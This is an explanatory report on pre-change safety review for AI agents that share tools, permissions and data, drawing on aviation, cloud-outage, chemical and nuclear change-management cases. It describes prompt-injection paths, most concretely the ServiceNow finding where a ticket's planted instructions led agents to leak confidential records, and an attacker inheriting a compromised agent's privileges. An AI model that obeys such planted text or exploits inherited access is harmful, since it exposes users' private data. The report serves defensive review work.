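# Reviewing changes to AI agents that share tools, permissions and data

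## What changes, and what agents share

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a database query or an email sender. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent similarly, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Under this definition, larger systems also have several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

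Some organisations already have many agents and change them constantly. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks might document their agents, the US bank BNY reports 20,000 employees building agents on one internal platform, and the payments company Stripe lets its teams create and modify agents continuously. Someone has to decide whether each change is safe. A component review assesses the risk of one agent, tool or permission on its own. A pre-change review assesses the whole system as it will be after a change, before that change takes effect. The two reviews can reach different conclusions because a change to one agent can affect others through the tools, permissions and data they share.

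### Three agents and their case notes

A small constructed system makes the remaining terms concrete. A company handles customer requests with three agents:

- Intake reads customer email and writes to shared case notes.
- Records reads the notes, looks up customer records in the company's database and writes the results back to the notes.
- Notify reads the notes and messages staff, and nobody else.

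Each agent works through permissions, which are rights to read, write or act on a resource. Either the agent or the account it uses can hold a permission, and the account is easy to overlook. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the credential in use can write. The agent can then write despite the policy, because its access depends on the credential.

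The case notes are shared state, meaning anything one agent can alter and another can read or depend on, such as files and queues. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging a proposed change to an agent from its existing logs, also includes shared budgets. If two agents draw on one monthly allowance of database queries, either can halt the other by using it up, even if they never exchange a message.

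A coupling is a connection through which a change or failure in one part alters the behaviour or risk of another. None of the three agents calls another directly, so the visible couplings all run through the notes. If Intake starts writing shorter summaries, Records has less text to act on and Notify has less to pass on, even though nobody changed either agent.

### Kinds of change

Changes to such a system come in at least eight kinds.

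| Kind of change | What it could be in the three-agent system |
|---|---|
| Model | The company moves Records to a newer model |
| Prompt | Someone adds a line to Intake's instructions |
| Tool | The database query tool gets a new default setting |
| Permission | Notify gains the right to message outside addresses |
| Data source | Intake starts to read web-chat transcripts as well as email |
| Handoff between agents | Records starts to call Notify directly instead of leaving a note |
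| Approval rule | Lookups of closed accounts no longer wait for a person's consent |
| Provider's update | A vendor alters the model it hosts, under the same name |

*Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025), which covers risk controls in banks, also mentions a wider group of users. That fits under data sources because new people now write the text that the agents read, even though the software stays the same.

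Two published procedures focus on authority. The risk-assessment template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) must be completed before deployment and again whenever authority changes. It covers what each agent may do, who delegated that right, and which agents hand work to which. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a more mechanical check that compares versioned descriptions of an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies. Either procedure would catch Notify's new right to message outsiders. But a new model or a reworded prompt can leave all of those fields unchanged, and there is some experimental evidence that such changes matter.

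Part of that evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran agents in a sandboxed command line and logged the runs. Given the logged inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced every recorded run, but a new model reproduced none of 99, so the old logs alone couldn't be used to estimate how much harm the new model would do. The researchers also tested a prompt change. They had a gate, a rule that blocks actions scored as too risky, and predicted its effect by replay, which means recomputing from recorded runs what a changed rule would have done. When they then mentioned the gate in the agent's prompt, the abort rate rose above the prediction, to 181 of 400 runs. One announcement in one sandbox isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere, but it is enough to rule out treating prompt edits as harmless by default.

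Tools can also have this problem, because a tool can change while every call to it remains valid. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) tested this by having a hosted model form a call to a synthetic tool, holding the call while it waited for permission, and meanwhile releasing a new version of the tool with a different default. All 12 held calls had the new version's effect instead of the one authorised when the model formed the call. The test shows that this failure can occur on an ordinary product path, but it used only one synthetic tool, so it can't show how often it does.

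When a provider makes an update, there may be no change request to review, because the organisation didn't make the change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update hosted models without explicit version changes. In *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for keeping inventories of agents in banks, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) observe that an agent that passed validation yesterday may run on materially different weights today. They add that someone inside the organisation can have much the same effect by editing a prompt outside the change-control process. Zhao and colleagues note that their replay method assumes everything outside the declared change stays as logged, and that an undeclared change to a tool, or to the model behind a fixed name, breaks that assumption. Rules for catching provider updates belong to the screening step.

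Agents can also drift into depending on one another without anyone requesting a change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. The organisation grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments. The other agents' reliance on the procurement agent grew through use, so a record of approved changes would not contain it.

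### The configured system

If a prompt, a tool default or a vendor's update can alter what an agent does, then an approval of the model alone covers too little. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, write the thing to be assessed as

$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

Here $M$ is the model, and $H$ is the harness, the software around the model: prompts, memory, tool definitions, retry logic, credential handling and user controls. $E$ is the environment where actions take effect, and $U$ is the user or institution that delegates authority to the system. The configured system is all of $S$.

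Changing only the harness can greatly raise a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same two features. These puzzle scores don't measure harm, but reviewers need to know a model's abilities to judge what an agent could do with a given permission. A reviewer who had judged either model under the weaker harness would have badly underestimated the system with the stronger one.

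The remaining elements also vary independently. Zhu and Cai separate four changes that people tend to group together as "more agentic": a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task and a more consequential environment. None implies another. For example, a model of any strength can have broad credentials or no authority to act at all. Hsu and colleagues make the same point about a single product, whose risk in a test environment with read-only credentials is very different from its risk with production credentials.

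Their draft turns this into a list of what identifies a deployment: the model and its version, the harness and its policy settings, the catalogue of tools, the credentials and roles, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and the time when all this was in force. For several agents, the list must also cover how they connect, who may delegate what to whom, and how credentials pass between them. The draft has no results from using the proposed scheme, but the list is still useful because a reviewer can compare it line by line before and after a change.

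For the three agents, the configured system consists of their models and harnesses, the case notes, the customer database, the email and messaging services, and the authority the company has delegated to each agent. The permission change in the table above widens Notify's authority without changing any model or prompt. It also widens the environment, which now includes any outside address that can receive a message.

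### The proposed change, one agent at a time

Suppose the company wants customers to get updates on their cases without going through staff, and proposes to let Notify message any outside address. A component review can use Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*. The rule addresses prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants text that an agent treats as instructions. Under the rule, until software can reliably detect and refuse such text, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally.

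Intake works on one message at a time and sees no private data beyond what the sender has just sent. A reviewer who treats the case notes as an internal source would fill in the form like this:

| Agent | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive systems or private data | Changes state or communicates externally | Properties held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Yes: customer email | No | Yes: writes notes | 2 |
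| Records | No | Yes: customer records | Yes: writes notes | 2 |
| Notify, today | No | Yes: lookup results in the notes | No: messages staff only | 1 |
| Notify, after the change | No | Yes: lookup results in the notes | Yes: messages outsiders | 2 |

Every row passes, but the reviewer would still have a concern about Notify. Hsu and colleagues grade agents' actions by how easily someone can undo them. They class external communication as hard to reverse and rank it above an internal write such as a case note. Under their scheme, adding a more consequential class of action would void Notify's earlier approval. So the reviewer looks at Notify again, perhaps asks for a cap on the number of messages and a log of recipients, and approves it. Intake and Records have not changed, so their approvals stand.

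The form depends on classifying the notes as internal, which looks correct from Notify's own description because only the company's agents write there. However, some of the text originally came from an outsider's email, so a stranger's words could influence a message that carries customer records out of the company. Later steps of the review examine whether this can actually happen and what would prevent it.

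### The order of the review

A review starts by listing the system's tools, permissions, data stores and the connections among them, because these can be listed even when everything the changed system might do can't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that conventional risk management expects a full list of activities before deployment, which isn't possible for agents with a broad operating scope. The usual response is to restrict the agents' actions until conventional assessment works, which rules out the broader uses.

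1. Screening takes in the proposed change and decides whether it needs a full review. It hands on a written statement of what will differ, with the versions before and after. Zhao and colleagues begin their own five-step assessment in the same way, with a declaration of the change and of the rule for deciding on it.
2. Mapping produces a dependency map, a graph whose nodes are agents, tools, permissions and data stores and whose edges are the couplings among them. The next step receives the part of the graph that the change can affect.
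3. The check of combined permissions works out the closure of the capabilities on the map: everything that becomes possible when the reviewer combines them until nothing new appears. It hands on the harmful outcomes that were out of reach before the change.
4. The analysis of interactions looks for harm that arises while every part works as designed, for instance when one agent acts on a note that another has since corrected. It adds these scenarios to the outcomes from step 3, along with the controls that should prevent them.
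5. The estimate of dependent failures asks how far a fault would spread and which parts would fail together. Here the concern is common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several parts fail and joint failure is therefore likelier than independence implies. The estimate tells the testers which scenarios and controls deserve the most runs.
6. Testing runs the changed system against those scenarios, and a staged release then exposes it to real work a little at a time. If an agent turns out to depend on something that the map lacks, the reviewer corrects the map and repeats the steps from there.

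## Why separate reviews miss connections between agents

The form for the three agents passed because each row described one agent, while the danger lay in the notes that all three share. Much larger organisations have missed connections despite far more documentation, as detailed accounts of four cases show. For an airliner, the missed connection was a function spread over several documents. At one internet company it was a permission that altered another program's data, and at a second it was two automatic processes that collided. On a commercial platform for AI agents, it was default settings that joined agents together.

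### A function spread over several documents

Boeing's 737 MAX, which regulators approved in 2017, is a version of the older 737 NG airliner with new engines. To give it acceptable handling, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019. The US regulator, the FAA, then asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

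Boeing first designed MCAS for use only in tightening turns at high speed. During flight tests, the company extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. The team's covering letter describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

Boeing didn't update its safety analysis to match. It had analysed Revision C of the software requirements, which held only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so the new values needed no new analysis. No one assessed MCAS as one complete function, either. Many certification documents were revisions of those for the older aircraft, so the description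 of MCAS was split across several of them, and the parts went to groups that weren't in touch with each other.

MCAS acted on readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The sensors that took these readings were unchanged from the older aircraft. In its own later review, the FAA (2021) put reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor first in its list of safety issues. The certification process covered each change and the "areas affected by the change", so the sensors fell outside its scope because MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The team recommended that the process also cover "areas affecting a change".

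A reviewer of the sensors would have seen unchanged equipment, and a reviewer of MCAS at Revision C would have seen a function that Boeing already used on a military tanker. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree. But a faulty sensor could also set off other cockpit warnings, which might distract the pilots from the stabiliser's movement. A reviewer would find that problem only by considering the sensor, MCAS and the crew together.

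Boeing had an analysis of combined failures for the whole aircraft. For these sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one side gives no reading and the other gives a false one, and rated it catastrophic. Because this was already the highest rating, Boeing did not redo the analysis when it added MCAS, so it never examined what MCAS would do after the milder failure of one sensor. A review of the whole system can therefore miss an important interaction if it considers only the worst case.

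The team believes that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose. That is plausible, but the team wrote it after two crashes had pointed to the sensor and the stabiliser. Before the crashes, the responsible FAA office had 24 engineers for all of Boeing's programmes and many long documents to read. The revision mismatch was easier to spot, because anyone who compared the two letters could have seen that Boeing had analysed one version and was about to certify another.

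Under the team's recommendation, the reviewer at the company with the three agents would have checked what influences Notify as well as the things it affects. The reviewer would then have found the case notes and, through them, customers' emails.

### A permission that changed another program's data

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of those sites got error pages for about three hours. According to Cloudflare (2025), the trouble began with an improvement to database permissions:

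1. Queries to a group of databases had been running through a shared system account. Engineers wanted them to run under each user's own account, so that limits and access rights could apply to users separately. At 11:05 UTC they began to make explicit an access that users already had implicitly, to a second set of underlying tables.
2. Users could now see descriptions of those tables. One program regularly asked for the columns of a certain table without specifying which database it meant. It had always received one list, and now it received duplicate entries from the second set as well.
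3. The program used this list to build a file of "features", the traits by which a machine-learning model judges whether a visitor is a bot. The extra entries more than doubled the number of rows.
4. Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. The software that handled traffic reserved memory for at most 200 features, and normally used about 60. The new file went over the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

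The permission change showed users accurate descriptions of tables they could already read, as its designers intended. A reviewer of the bot detector would have found no change to review, and a reviewer of the traffic software would have found a limit more than three times the current need. To predict the failure, someone had to follow the data from the permission through the query and the file to the limit.

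Reviewers would also have had to trace the change to more than one system that depended on it. Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one. The newer version returned errors, while the older one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have seen many false positives, which a reviewer who checked only for crashes would have missed.

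To spot this path in advance, the reviewer would have had to find every query that relied on seeing only one database, and Cloudflare doesn't report how many there were. Even a reviewer who found the right path could have thought it harmless, because doubling 60 features gives 120, well under the limit of 200. Cloudflare states that the rows more than doubled, but its published figures don't show how the file exceeded the limit. Generating the file once under the new permissions and loading it on a test machine would have been more reliable than estimating its size.

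Cloudflare introduced the permission to its databases gradually, but this made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, the database cluster produced a new file, which went to the whole network at once. Only the updated parts of the cluster produced bad files, so each run could yield a good file or a bad one. The network recovered and then failed again, and the engineers first suspected an attack.

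The same thing can happen when someone widens a permission that an agent uses. If the account behind Records gains access to an archive of old customer data, Records may return former addresses alongside current ones. Notify may then pass on a former address, even though nobody has edited either agent.

### Two automatic processes that collided

Many services from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, depend on its database service, DynamoDB. Late on 19 October 2025, programs trying to connect to DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region could no longer find its address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces this to the automation that maintained the service's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses.

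The automation had two components. A Planner regularly wrote new plans that listed which servers should receive traffic. An Enactor applied them, and AWS ran three independent copies of it in separate locations for resilience. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in force. After finishing, it deleted any plans that were much older than the one it had just applied.

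That night one Enactor passed the check and then met unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and started its clean-up. Just then the first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed all of the service's addresses from its main regional entry in the directory. The deletion also left the automation in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan, so staff had to repair it by hand.

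They restored the directory about two and a half hours later, but new virtual servers kept failing to launch. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and needs the DynamoDB database to maintain those leases. Many had lapsed during the outage, and when the database returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this. Launches did not return to normal until 1:50 the next afternoon, about fourteen hours after the outage began.

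Each rule in the Enactor looks sensible by itself: check before writing, retry when another copy is in the way, and delete what is obsolete. Checking only once is also adequate if the write follows quickly, as it normally did. A review of one Enactor would not include a second one running at a different speed. An inventory that lists programs rather than running copies would also hide the problem, because it would list the Enactor only once and the collision involves two copies.

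AWS calls the event an "unlikely interaction", but programmers have long known this type of fault, which they call time-of-check to time-of-use. A reviewer could hardly have listed every order in which several delayed processes might act, but could have asked how old the check might be by the time of the write. A pre-change review might not have prompted that question, because AWS describes a latent defect and names no recent change that exposed it. The last natural opportunity to ask may have been when the company built or altered the automation.

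The held tool calls in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* had a gap between checking and acting. Agents that share notes or wait for approval have similar gaps. If the Records agent reads a customer's status and writes it to the shared notes ten minutes later, it may overwrite a correction that arrived in between.

### Defaults that connect agents

ServiceNow sells software for handling work such as IT incidents, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (November 2025) describes research by the security company AppOmni into how these agents find one another. An agent that can't complete a task alone can enlist another, even if nobody has placed the two in a common workflow. Three default settings make this possible: the standard language models support agent discovery, the platform groups agents on the same channel into one team,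 and it marks each agent as discoverable on publication.

Aaron Costello of AppOmni tested two ServiceNow agents on the same channel, one that sorts incident tickets and another that can read and alter records. A user with few rights planted instructions in a ticket. When an administrator had the first agent process that ticket, it called on the second agent, which copied confidential text to a place where the first user could read it. By default, the agents act with the rights of the person who starts the task, even if someone else wrote the text they read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation.

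Someone reviewing the sorting agent would see a program that reads and summarises tickets, while someone reviewing the records agent would see a more powerful program that only administrators can use. Neither description has to mention the other agent, because the link comes from the channel on which the company publishes both. Every new agent on that channel adds more links. If all $n$ agents in a team can enlist each other, there are $n(n-1)$ possible handoffs, counting each direction separately. Adding an eleventh agent therefore raises the number from 90 to 110, without an edit to any of the other ten.

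Hindsight matters less in this case than in the other three, since an administrator can look up team membership and discoverability at any time. It is harder to know that these settings matter. AppOmni found that users often don't realise that the platform has grouped their agents. A list of the settings would also show only which agents can enlist which, so the reviewer would still have to work out which agents read text from outsiders and which have powerful tools. The check of combined permissions brings these facts together, and it is based on a proof that parts that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

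AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, and it describes its own tests rather than an attack on a customer. Its finding is good evidence that the path exists, especially since ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, but it doesn't show how many companies have left it open.

### Whether such accidents are avoidable

In all four cases, a better review might have helped. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems no review would be enough. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in a 1984 book. His argument depends on two properties of a system, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or immediately understand.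 It has tight coupling if its parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly affects many others.

Perrow held that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he called "normal". His argument requires both properties. The encyclopedia article *Normal Accidents* explains that even an unexpected combination of failures does not cause a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical.

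He also argued that the usual remedy, adding backups and safety devices, makes the system more complex and encourages people to take risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The AWS outage fits this argument well, because the company ran three Enactors so that it could survive the loss of one, and the collision could not have happened with only one running.

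Perrow's theory is less successful at predicting accidents across whole industries. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) compares his classification with accident records. He rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated manufacturing and mining much lower, although refineries, chemical plants and mines have had many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some of his ratings from how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular.

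Another reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations did hazardous work but had long safety records. They credited technical expertise, stable processes, constant attention to small problems and a willingness to let front-line staff act on what they know. If these operations are complex and tightly coupled, good organisation can prevent the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

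However, Leveson and colleagues dispute that premise. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made the coupling loose. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handoffs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert a landing. Both examples lack the properties that Perrow thought dangerous, so they don't refute him.

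The high-reliability findings are also hard to transfer to AI agents. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in high-reliability organisations know almost everything technical about their work, and that their processes are relatively stable. A company has neither advantage if its employees build thousands of agents on models that a provider can change without notice. Skilled staff still help once something has gone wrong. AWS's engineers traced the outage to the directory within fifty minutes, but Cloudflare's engineers needed almost three hours to stop the bad files, partly because they first suspected an attack.

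Leveson and colleagues conclude, more usefully, that engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple a system. They advocate their own method of safety analysis, but the four cases support them on this point. The table's measures for MCAS are ones the Joint Authorities Technical Review found missing. The others are steps Cloudflare and AWS announced after their outages, and AppOmni's advice to ServiceNow's customers.

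| Case | Why the fault could spread | What would loosen the coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | One sensor could make MCAS move the stabiliser | Comparing several sensors, and limiting how far MCAS can move the stabiliser |
| Cloudflare | Every new file went to the whole network | Checking internal files as strictly as users' files, and adding switches that turn off a feature everywhere |
| AWS | Deleting one plan removed every address | Extra protection against applying a wrong plan |
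| ServiceNow | Agents on a team could enlist each other | Separate teams for separate tasks, and a person's approval before powerful tools act |

None of these measures requires anyone to predict the particular accident. Dulac and colleagues compare this with lifeboats, which are useful whatever makes a ship sink. The measures also have drawbacks. Cloudflare distributes its file quickly because attackers change tactics quickly, so delaying it for extra checks would leave customers exposed for longer. Separate teams of agents can't help one another with unusual requests. Leveson and colleagues accept that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, and that engineers have to weigh safety against cost and performance.

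The strong version of Perrow's theory, that whole kinds of technology are bound to have accidents, therefore has little support. His weaker point, that people can't list every interaction in a complex system, fits all four cases. But the cases can't show how often missed couplings cause harm, because we know about them only through what went wrong. Cloudflare has probably made many permission changes that altered another program's data without consequences, but its account doesn't include a count of them.

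Perrow's theory also focuses on failures that combine, while Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can happen when no part has failed. In the ServiceNow finding, for example, the agents behaved as ServiceNow had intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, observes that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. For the company with the three agents, that means finding out whose text can end up in the case notes, how soon Notify acts on it, and whether anyone could stop a message before it is sent.

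## Deciding which changes need a full review

An organisation that edits its agents every day can't trace every path through the system before each edit, so it has to decide which changes need that full review and which can go ahead after a lighter check. Operators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have faced the same decision for decades, and their rules are a useful starting point for reviewing changes to agents.

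### Like for like at chemical plants

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes how the changes that led to it began with a small leak. Staff dealt with the leak for a while by spraying cooling water onto the outside of a reactor. An additive had made the water rich in nitrates, which cracked the reactor's shell. The day after staff found the crack, managers decided to replace the reactor with a temporary bypass pipe. They didn't know why the reactor had cracked, and they hadn't fully assessed the risks of the pipe.

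The plant installed the pipe without formal design or testing. Someone proposed supports that might have prevented the failure, but the plant never installed them, so only a few scaffold poles supported the pipe. It held for some weeks, then was probably under more severe conditions than before during a start-up that departed from the written procedure because the plant was short of nitrogen. The exact trigger remains uncertain because the explosion destroyed the control-room records and killed the most useful witnesses.

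The bypass pipe was obviously an engineering change, but the cooling water was easy to overlook because it was a quick fix for a nuisance, much like an extra line in an agent's prompt. Mundy doubts that even a formal review would have caught the danger, because that might have required both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how the steel could corrode. Screening can therefore fail because nobody recognises the change as a change, or because the people who look at it lack the relevant knowledge.

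OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, requires plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to have written "management of change" procedures. Its standard, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, employers must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time it needs and who must authorise it. They must also train the affected workers before start-up and update the plant's safety information.

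The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification. An industry standard quoted in the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* calls this "like for like". For example, a worker can swap a worn valve for another that meets the same specification without starting the management of change procedure. Under a 1996 OSHA letter of interpretation, a slight modification still goes through that procedure, and if a modification is significant enough to alter the plant's safety information, the employer must also carry out a safety review before start-up.

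This exemption depends on how complete the specification is. Suppose a company's specification for a database tool lists the inputs and outputs but not the default settings. A new version with a different default would then count as like for like, even though a changed default is what altered the held calls in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*.

Two other parts of the chemical rule also apply well to agents. OSHA treats a group of interconnected vessels as a single process, so an employer can't assess one vessel on its own. Similarly, Intake, Records and Notify form one system because they share the case notes. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions may also need the procedure. If a person has to approve lookups of closed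 accounts, giving that job to someone with half the time for it changes the system, even though the approval rule stays the same.

### Prior approval at nuclear plants

Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the analyses that show it to be safe. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), doesn't approve every change to what the report describes. Section 50.59 of its rules, published in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the operator go ahead alone if the change leaves the technical specifications in the licence intact and meets none of eight criteria. The operator needs prior approval if the change would:

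1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the report has already evaluated;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident already evaluated;
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make possible an accident of a different type from any evaluated before;
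6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any evaluated before;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the safety analyses used.

To judge whether an accident has become more frequent, an operator needs an estimate of how frequent it was, and few organisations could give one for their agents. But a reviewer can recognise a new type of accident without estimating a probability, by checking it against a list of the accidents already considered. For example, Notify could message only staff before the proposed change, but afterwards it could send a customer's record to a stranger.

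The criterion on methods is easy to forget with agents. Suppose the company approved Notify after a language model graded its test messages, and someone later replaces the grading model. Under a rule like section 50.59, that replacement counts as a change even though Notify is the same, because the evidence for Notify's safety now comes from a different method.

Nuclear plant operators must write down why a change didn't need approval, and they must send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. Earlier changes count as part of the safety report even if the operator hasn't yet added them, so the next reviewer has to start from the plant as it is now. Boeing failed to start from the current design in the same way when it reviewed MCAS.

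Another NRC rule, Section 50.65(a)(4) of eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, covers work that happens at the same time. Operators must assess and manage the added risk before starting maintenance. In practice, this means looking at the whole plant, including equipment already out of service.

Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. Taking one pump out for repair raises the chance of having no cooling to 1 in 100, which the operator might accept for an afternoon. A second team could ask to repair the other pump and make the same calculation. Each request looks acceptable if the other pump is running, but granting both leaves the reactor with no cooling.

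### What six cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies cover both change and interconnection in their guidance on agents. CISA (2026), one of the US partners, announced the guidance's release on 1 May 2026.

The agencies recommend evaluating agents with different tools, models and access to resources, and with other agents present or absent. Operators should log changes to identities and privileges, audit them for drift, and keep a list of approved tools and versions. They should also widen an agent's access and autonomy in phases and be able to return to a version known to work. No agent should be able to modify its own privileges. People must decide which actions need human approval, so an organisation following this advice wouldn't let an agent decide whether its own upgrade needed a review.

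The agencies give a hypothetical example of interconnection that is close to the three-agent system. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. It adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked only at start-up. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies call traditional analysis of single components "insufficient" and advise operators to check authority at every request, separate agents with different functions, and control the handoffs between them.

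The agencies based their recommendations on expert judgement and invented scenarios, and they give no figures for how well the recommendations work. They also do not set out a procedure for deciding which changes need a new review. Their broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out Records, because it handles customers' private data. A company that uses such an agent anyway needs its own rule for screening changes.

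### A screening procedure for agents

The industrial rules and the agencies' advice can be combined into six steps.

1. **Write the change down.** The statement gives the versions before and after, the reason for the change and the person responsible. A temporary change also gets an end date. Mundy recommends tracking these dates so that a plant doesn't keep running for years on something it assessed only for a few weeks.
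2. **Check whether it is like for like.** The replacement must meet a written specification that covers everything other parts rely on, including defaults, limits and access rights. A new password for the same account passes. A new model doesn't, because no specification describes everything a model does.
3. **Look for a new reader, writer, destination or authority.** A reader is anyone or anything that can now see data it couldn't see before. A writer is a new source of text or data, including an outsider. A destination is a new place that data or actions can reach. An authority is a new right to act, or the removal of a limit or an approval. Any one of these calls for a full review.
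4. **If there is none, check for changed behaviour.** The owners of the changed agent, and of every agent that uses its output, compare results before and after on the same inputs. They ask for a full review if an existing safeguard depends on the behaviour, or if the agent can take actions that are hard to undo.
5. **Add everything else that is in progress.** The reviewer assesses the change together with other pending changes and with any safeguards that are switched off at the time.
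6. **Compare the result with the last full review.** If small changes have added up to a large one, the system needs a full review even when the latest change is minor.

The table applies the third and fourth steps to a password change and to the eight kinds of change introduced earlier.

| Change | What it adds | Review |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the database password | Nothing | Record it |
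| Records moves to a newer model | Different behaviour | Limited, or full if a safeguard relies on how Records behaves |
| Someone adds a line to Intake's instructions | Different behaviour | Limited |
| The query tool now returns closed accounts by default | A reader: Records sees more data | Full |
| Notify can message outside addresses | A destination and an authority | Full |
| Intake reads web-chat transcripts | Writers: everyone who uses the chat | Full |
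| Records calls Notify directly | An authority: Records can trigger messages | Full |
| Lookups of closed accounts no longer wait for consent | An authority | Full |
| A vendor alters the model it hosts | Unknown | Limited, once someone notices |

The proposal to let Notify message customers passed the earlier form, where the reviewer had classed the case notes as internal. Under this screening, it goes to a full review because it adds a destination. The screener doesn't need to know that some text in the notes came from strangers, because the full review is meant to find that out.

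The procedure can still miss problems. Suppose the new line in Intake's instructions makes it copy customers' messages word for word instead of summarising them. This adds no reader, writer, destination or authority, but far more of a stranger's text now reaches Records and Notify. The limited check would catch this only if the owners of those two agents looked at the new notes, so the fourth step includes those owners. Mundy similarly recommends involving people with direct experience of the plant as well as engineers.

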